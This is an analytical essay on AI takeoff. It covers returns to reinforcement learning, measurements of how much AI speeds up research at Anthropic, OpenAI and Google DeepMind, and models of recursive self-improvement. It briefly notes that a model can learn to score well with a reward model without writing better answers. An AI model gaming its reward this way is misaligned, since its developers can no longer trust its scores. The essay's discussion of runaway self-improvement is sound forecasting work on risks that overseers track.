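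In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. This is good evidence against hidden jumps in the training itself, although the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems and the method did not change.

Changes in method can shift the whole curve. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the network's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200. A developer can remove an obstacle like this overnight, but the gains so far have been the kind that rivals match within months.

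Predictions are less reliable in subjects other than the one a model was trained on. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to two training runs, then continued each run to nearly twice the computation. Performance followed the predictions closely in mathematics but was more erratic in programming and planning. By the end, the run that mixed mathematics and programming was levelling off, while the run on mathematics alone was still improving at a steady rate for each doubling of computation.

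### The cost of scaling up

Ord makes the more pessimistic case about pace, based on the slopes in charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. Letting a model think 100 times as long typically raised its score on a hard benchmark from about 20 to 80 percent. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Ten times the training therefore raised scores about as much as three times the thinking.

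Developers could still afford it at first, because they had started from almost nothing. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit:

| Reinforcement learning | Total cost of training | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The early tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute, while the later ones multiply it. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that after perhaps one more tenfold increase, reinforcement learning could no longer grow this way without greatly increasing total compute. He calculated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million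 times as much reinforcement learning.

Progress, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete, did not slow in 2026. Ord's arithmetic could still be right, because it describes the return on more computation with the same method and base model, and developers can improve both. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the training. Companies also seem to have spent more on thinking time, as Ord expected, including on teams of agents. They publish too little for outsiders to tell how much each of these causes contributed to the gains of 2026.

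More computing power can contribute only a limited amount by itself. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and by Ord's rule it would help as much as letting the model reason three times as long. Much faster progress would require better methods, better base models or cheaper reasoning.

Heavy spending on thinking time also makes a jump less likely to surprise people. As Patel pointed out to Brown, a company that spends enormous amounts on a hard problem today can see roughly what an ordinary user will be able to do in a few years. The expensive version is a slightly worse precursor of the later one, in Christiano's sense.

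### Tasks without a checkable answer

Programs can check a sum or run code, but they can't reliably judge whether an essay is good or a research project is worth starting. If reinforcement learning improves only abilities that developers can score, it is a narrower method than the results in mathematics suggest. If it also improves general judgment, some of the most important abilities are by-products of the training, as the ability to do science was a by-product of natural selection.

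The early signs were mixed. In a blind comparison run by OpenAI, people preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's by a wide margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. During a reasoning-focused stage of R1's development, its AIME score rose from 59 to 74 percent, while its score on AlpacaEval, which tests how good general answers seem, rose only from 50.1 to 55.8.

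DeepSeek later raised the AlpacaEval score to 87.6, mainly by also training on general tasks. It scored answers to these tasks with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. A model can learn to score well with the reward model without writing better answers, so DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues describe tasks without a dependable reward as an open problem for the method.

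Studies from 2026 show that improvement in one subject does not reliably carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not all of its other abilities. In the study of search agents, learning to search did not change performance in mathematics. These tests mostly have answers that can be scored, so they provide little evidence about taste or judgment.

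The experiments with tiny models suggest that reinforcement learning helps a model transfer a skill to a new setting only if the pre-training data included that setting. Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving a familiar kind of arithmetic from one setting to another, such as from zoo animals to schoolteachers. Reinforcement learning helped when the new setting made up 1 percent of the pre-training data, but not when it made up 0.1 percent. Frontier models are trained on text about almost everything, so this condition may be easy to meet for most human work, but it would be harder to meet for work that nobody has written about yet.

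Researchers at AI companies disagree less about this than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of Zyphra describes a future in which AI excels at anything people turn into a test or a training exercise but still falls short in the real world. Millidge thinks this future is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, expects models to keep running into areas where their judgment is worse or they can't check their own work. Schulman thinks this is one reason people don't become 100 times as productive when they use a model that writes far more code than they do.

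### Scores for jumps and pace

Reinforcement learning on reasoning scores 0.8, which is slight evidence against jumps. Developers train directly for only some of the abilities that matter, so the cut to about a third that the AI Impacts survey suggested for measures other than product features would be too strong here. As a rough guess, developers worked this directly on the ability in question in 40 percent of technologies that made a ten-year jump and 50 percent of those that never did. The ratio of 0.8 lowers a 10 percent chance of a jump to about 8 percent. On the same guesses, finding that reasoning was still purely a by-product of predicting text would have scored 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2.

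The jump score should rise to 1 if training on checkable problems produces large gains in abilities that nobody trained for. It should rise to 1.5 if a model learns, without a teacher, to solve whole classes of problems that its base model fails to solve in many thousands of attempts. It should fall to 0.67 if developers find dependable ways to score work such as research proposals and progress on that work matches predictions as closely as progress in mathematics does now.

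The score for pace is 1.2, slightly in favour of faster progress. Reinforcement learning gives developers a second way to turn computing power into ability, and small changes in method can still raise the limit on what it achieves. The score is not higher because the cheapest increases are probably over and success in one subject does not reliably spread to others. The present rate of progress also includes any speed-up the method has already brought, so only further gains count towards a faster takeoff.

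The pace score should rise to 1.5 if training on checkable tasks starts to improve models' research judgment consistently, or if a tenfold increase in training starts to improve performance much more than a threefold increase in thinking time. It should fall to 1 if new methods stop raising the best performance models can reach and developers can make further progress only by paying for more tokens.

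## Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

Feedback, the last of the four criteria, depends on how much AI systems already help to build their successors. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is with AI's help than without it. Nobody can observe it directly, because no leading company will stop using AI for a year to measure how much it would achieve without it.

People rely on five kinds of indirect evidence to measure AI's contribution to AI research. From weakest to strongest, they are the share of code that AI writes, researchers' estimates of their own speed-up, the share of research tasks that AI completes, controlled trials, and the rate at which new models improve. The first three mostly measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Trials can show cause and effect, but only on small tasks. The rate of improvement is the result that matters,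 but it doesn't show what caused the improvement.

### Code and agent hours

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's new code in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

A high share of code is compatible with almost any speed-up, because researchers do many things besides writing code. If AI makes a fraction f of someone's work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

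1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If AI wrote code instantly, a researcher who had spent a fifth of the week coding would work at most 1.25 times as fast, and one who had spent half the week on it at most twice as fast.

Code volume is a misleading measure for a related reason. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed Anthropic's code output for the second quarter of 2026. If every project needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the results, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If that work originally took half the time, output can again at most double. A 45-fold increase is far beyond that, so engineers must now be writing much more code for each result. One reader of Kwa's analysis described this happening in product development, where a team could test many more ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa's modelling is a personal view, and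 others at METR disagree with it.

OpenAI publishes a similar measure in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). For each human workday in its research organisation, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. The report also describes researchers who run several coding agents at once, contribute code faster and start more experiments. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures running time, not discoveries or better models. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach raises it as much as one that succeeds in the same time. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these numbers because research has many other bottlenecks.

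Spending on agents is slightly better evidence, since a company is unlikely to keep paying for useless help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day. But a company racing its rivals might pay that much for a fairly small gain.

### Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up

Staff can account for work that code counts miss, but they have to imagine what they would have done without AI. Their answers also depend on what they are asked. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and how much AI increased the value of everything they produced. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending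 on the wording.

People answer differently because AI changes what they choose to do. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive display of some data, which would have taken two days by hand. By a measure of speed, AI saved two days. But the researcher would never have built the display without AI, and it may barely improve the project.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier research had badly misjudged their own speed-up.

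Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. The company suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argued that Anthropic would then be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. The essay judged a gain this large very unlikely.

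By October, staff answering informal polls with emoji reactions said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of such estimates. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a staff survey. METR found in its review that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

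METR's other main objection was that the argument considered only complete automation. AI could speed up research a great deal, with many of the same dangers, before it could do all of the work. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Outsiders could not check much of Anthropic's evidence because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report relied heavily on unpublished material, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

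### The share of research that AI can do

Anthropic and OpenAI now also measure how much of their research AI carries out. These measurements do not require anyone to guess how fast the research would go without AI, but they are hard to convert into an estimate of how much AI speeds it up.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks for July 2026 from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the work on a scale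 devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). At level 4, AI leads, doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did none of the work entirely alone. At least 90 percent of the work involved close collaboration with AI or a larger role for AI.

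The index counts how much work has reached level 4, so a modest improvement could have raised it from 1 to 26 percent in six months if many tasks were just below that level in February. Anthropic also used its own model as the judge, and a model may overrate or underrate work done by similar models. The company plans to let outside evaluators work on site and monitor these figures, which would help with this possible bias.

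The 26 percent figure alone is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up staff. If it represents 26 percent of staff time, AI now does that part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, then staff are 1.35 times as fast by the formula for partial speed-ups. If AI also makes a further 64 percent that involves collaboration 1.5 times as fast, staff are 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's index is consistent with either result.

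In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, estimated that agents had completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

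How much time this saves depends on how long people spend giving instructions and checking results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, handing it over and checking it takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task by hand if the agent fails:

| Kind of task | Agent's success rate | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
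| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| Code for running models | 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |

Doubling the success rate from 23 to 46 percent would raise the speed-up from about 1.07 to 1.4. The gain would be larger if failed attempts still produced something useful, and smaller if people unknowingly accepted bad work.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, people try them on harder tasks, so the success rate can stay level while the agents get better. It can also rise because people have learnt which tasks to avoid giving them. And the tasks leave out some of the most important parts of research. In its September report, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results were worth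 pursuing.

### METR's controlled trials

A trial avoids much of this guesswork by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, says the developers had expected to take 24 percent less time and outside experts had predicted savings of 38 to 39 percent. The developers' estimates of AI's effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points on average. This error is the main reason to distrust surveys, although the tools have improved a lot since then.

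METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR did not consider these figures reliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks in case METR made them work without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

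A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks where it helps. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of all tasks by 80 percent and does nothing for the other half, so the true saving is 40 percent. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will find a saving of only 27 percent. METR therefore thought the true speed-up was probably higher than its estimate, but could not tell by how much.

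METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some also produced better tests or documentation when they had AI.

These problems will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because developers will lose more by working without it. Even a perfect version of the trial would measure only how quickly people finish programming tasks. A company's models improve faster only if the time saved leads to better training methods, and finding those often requires large experiments that programmers can't speed up.

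### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The rate at which models improve reflects all of these bottlenecks, so it is the best measure of the overall result. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt to measure that rate and to work out how much of any change in it came from AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic offered one team member a job during this period. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

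The central measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

Other choices in the analysis matter more. Different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test questions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later increase, or because rivals tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

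The slope can also change for reasons other than AI's help with research. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, it compared several trends, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. If reasoning models have been on a steeper line since o1, progress would appear to speed up once all the best models were reasoning models, whether or not AI helped with the research.

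METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Press coverage tended to omit this range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters, because developers can most easily train for these tasks.

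METR then guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other factors had probably contributed a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. That is plausible, since Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which could pay for many new staff. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more of them.

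AI mostly helped people do research and rarely did it for them. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported early signs that this might change soon.

The published version omits much of the evidence for these conclusions. Anthropic removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast its training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. The 80 percent figure, which is the most important one for feedback, is therefore also the hardest for outsiders to check. According to METR, much of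 the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Midway through METR's review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

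The result was higher than some informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report as part of the same project, looking at the models the company had on 15 July. The disagreement over whether the speed-up had reached twofold mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the reason.

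Anthropic had privately thought that its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR replied that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below two.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended version that it had met it. Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is weaker evidence about the present speed-up than it might seem.

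### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind measured its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

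This is strong evidence against using the share of code as a measure of acceleration, and it suggests that Anthropic's experience is not typical. A steady trend does not quite prove that AI contributed nothing, because discoveries may be getting harder to find and AI may have made up for that.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, gave a different impression in an interview a few weeks later. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The trend may have changed since the October figures, or he may have meant that AI now does a lot of the work. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October finding should count for more until Google publishes new data.

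### Reconciling the twelvefold and twofold figures

Anthropic's staff thought they were 12 times as fast, while METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. Cotra argues that both estimates could be roughly right.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because training methods get better. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods must contribute three units instead of one to double the total from two units to four. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other causes.

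Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling that rate requires nine times as much work. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so by now researchers would need to work perhaps 10 times as fast.

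That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same reasoning could have supported almost any large number the staff had given. Tripling the rate of discovery takes about five times as much work from researchers if their work matters twice as much as experiments, but 27 times as much if it matters half as much. The reasoning does show that a very large speed-up for individual researchers need not mean a similar speed-up in model progress.

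### The likely size of the contribution

METR's figures can be converted into an estimate of research acceleration. If progress is P times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share a of the increase, then without AI progress would run at 1 + (1 − a)(P − 1) times the old rate. Dividing P by that gives the acceleration from AI:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Share of the increase due to AI | Research acceleration |
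|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 |

A factor of about 1.6 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic in late 2026, with anything from 1.2 to 2.1 quite possible. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025. That help was probably small, given that experienced developers were slower with AI in METR's first trial.

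The other measures mostly suggest that AI has an effect but give little indication of its size. The rise in AI-led work at Anthropic and the doubling of agents' success rate at OpenAI are both consistent with AI's contribution becoming important during 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's evaluation of public models, also found that the skills needed for AI research were improving quickly at more than one company. But OpenAI has not published an outside assessment like Anthropic's, and Google's trend was steady. If the factor is 1.6 at Anthropic, perhaps 1.3 at OpenAI and close to 1 at Google, the average for the three is about 1.3.

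Much larger contributions from AI are hard to reconcile with the scores. Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year on AECI before the acceleration and about 26 points a year after it, which is 1.9 times the old rate. Progress at ten times the old rate would have added 136 points in a year.

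## Scoring whether AI-assisted research speeds itself up

AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway, in which faster research produces better models that speed up the next round even more. A shortage of good ideas, computing power or people to do the remaining work could break that cycle.

### The work that AI leaves to people

If AI does a share s of the work in no time, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by at most

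1 ÷ (1 − s)

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, so the speed-up could be at most a factor of 1.35. A factor of 1.7 would require Claude to lead at least 41 percent.

| Share of the work that takes no time | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 41% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The bound rises slowly at first and steeply near the end. Raising the share of tasks automated from 98 to 99 percent doubles it, as does raising the share from zero to 50 percent. Steady automation could therefore cause research to speed up suddenly at a late stage, provided that AI eventually learned to do the last few tasks too.

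By METR's rounded figures, Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused about 80 percent of the increase, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is more than 1.35. The most likely explanation is that AI also speeds up work that people still lead. But AI may have contributed less than METR thought, or the tasks that Claude leads may take up more than 26 percent of the time. A case where AI led half of the work and models improved no faster than before would be more revealing, because the delay would have to come from something AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments. Google DeepMind may already be such a case, since AI writes most of its production code but its rate of progress has stayed steady.

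Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code fits the most likely explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added eight times as much code per person as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that the value of their output grows with the square root of code times the square root of everything else. If everything else stayed the same, researchers became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

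That answer barely changes if extra code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have spent less time coding, so each hour of coding must have become far more than eight times as productive, which freed a lot of time for other things. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, so the gain per hour must have been smaller.

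The weak assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that Anthropic's new code might be 1.5 times as wordy as the old, and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. The eightfold increase in code would then shrink to 2.7-fold, and the gain in productivity to 1.6-fold. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5-fold.

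Progress also depends on computing power, so model progress speeds up less than researchers do. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is to raise the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55, which turns Kwa's 2.5 into 1.7 and the colleague's 1.6 into 1.3. Both results are within the range consistent with METR's figures.

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the human share of the work will disappear. He thinks AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers.

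*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished submissions to a leading AI conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at choosing what to test and at recognising that an approach had failed. Newer models may do better, but until they do, these remaining tasks will limit how much AI can speed up research.

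### How quickly improvements get harder to find

Even if AI could do all of the research, progress might still slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes this with r, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort on it doubles. Software here means everything that makes AI better except the chips, and its quality doubles when the same chips can do twice as much cognitive work.

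If quality S and total effort E both start at 1, the definition gives

S = E^r

For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of software quality also doubles the research labour, and twice the labour does the same work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes

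2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 the factor is 0.89, so progress keeps speeding up. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27 days | 19 days | 12 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 0.8 | 36 days | 60 days | 120 days |

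Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. At r = 0.8, software would double six times in less than ten months, a 64-fold improvement. At r = 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about nine months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

Estimates of r rest on thin evidence. Forethought relies mainly on work by Epoch AI, including *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which compares how quickly software improved with how quickly research effort grew. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

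Forethought then raised the estimate for present-day AI to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after pre-training. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. That range runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it gives little indication of whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, criticise the data behind such figures, including their own. Researchers often measure research effort by counting the papers in a field, but fields borrow from one another. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a kind of connection inspired by work on computer vision. The equation also comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year,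 and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

### Whether computing power limits experiments

The biggest dispute about r is whether a huge increase in AI researchers would help much without more chips for their experiments. Nearly all the past improvement in AI software came while computing power was growing quickly, so that growth may have caused some of the improvement.

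Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show how much this could matter. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort, because that was about its share of spending, which makes r about 0.96. If the chips stay fixed, only the researchers' one-third of the weight can grow, and the number that has to exceed 1 falls to about 0.32. The same adjustment brings all of their estimates below 1. Even if r were 1.2 before the adjustment, each doubling would take about 41 percent longer than the last.

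Forethought gives several reasons why researchers might get around this limit. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A huge number of AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment started and stop the experiment as soon as its result was clear.

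However, some improvements work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better pre-training methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If that pattern holds, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might soon run out of usable improvements. But researchers may have looked for large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips. In that case, they could find other improvements if the supply stopped growing.

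Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The way companies use their chips gives evidence both for and against such replacement. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, which a company probably wouldn't pay for if reasoning could replace them. But the share going to its coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI must think more AI labour is worth giving up some experiments.

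Limited computing power probably won't stop AI from speeding up research, but it makes runaway progress on a fixed number of chips unlikely. The number of chips will keep growing, partly because better models bring in revenue that pays for more of them. This loop could also speed up progress, but only as fast as companies can build data centres.

### The time needed for each round

The formula for r treats software as improving continuously. In practice, an AI system has to finish work on its successor before the successor can start work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time. He proves that capability can grow towards a vertical asymptote, reaching infinity by a fixed date, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

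The reason is that each round adds only a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds. If every round lasts at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, however much each one adds. Rounds that last a year, then half a year, a third of a year and a quarter of a year don't shrink fast enough either, because their total length grows without limit. But if each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years they have gone through infinitely many doublings.

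Nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord thinks the generation time would reach a floor, since a new way of making chips can take decades and a better pre-training run takes months. A system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that is only a small part of what makes AI better. Forethought replies that training could get shorter. If efficiency improved 30-fold, a company could cut training time to a third and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing power. But training time would also reach a floor eventually.

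Growth could still be extremely fast without an asymptote. If an explosion occurs, Ord expects growth to speed up as machines replace people, then continue at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and finally level off. Research running ten times as fast as before would deliver a decade of progress every year.

The generation time also affects jumps, because a new model can get ahead of the earlier trend only by what one round of faster progress adds. With a new model every three months, a ten-year jump would require progress at 41 times the old rate, the same as after three months of secrecy. With a new model every month, it would require 121 times the old rate. Shorter rounds make progress faster but divide it into smaller steps. Feedback is most likely to cause a jump if research speeds up enormously while training still takes months.

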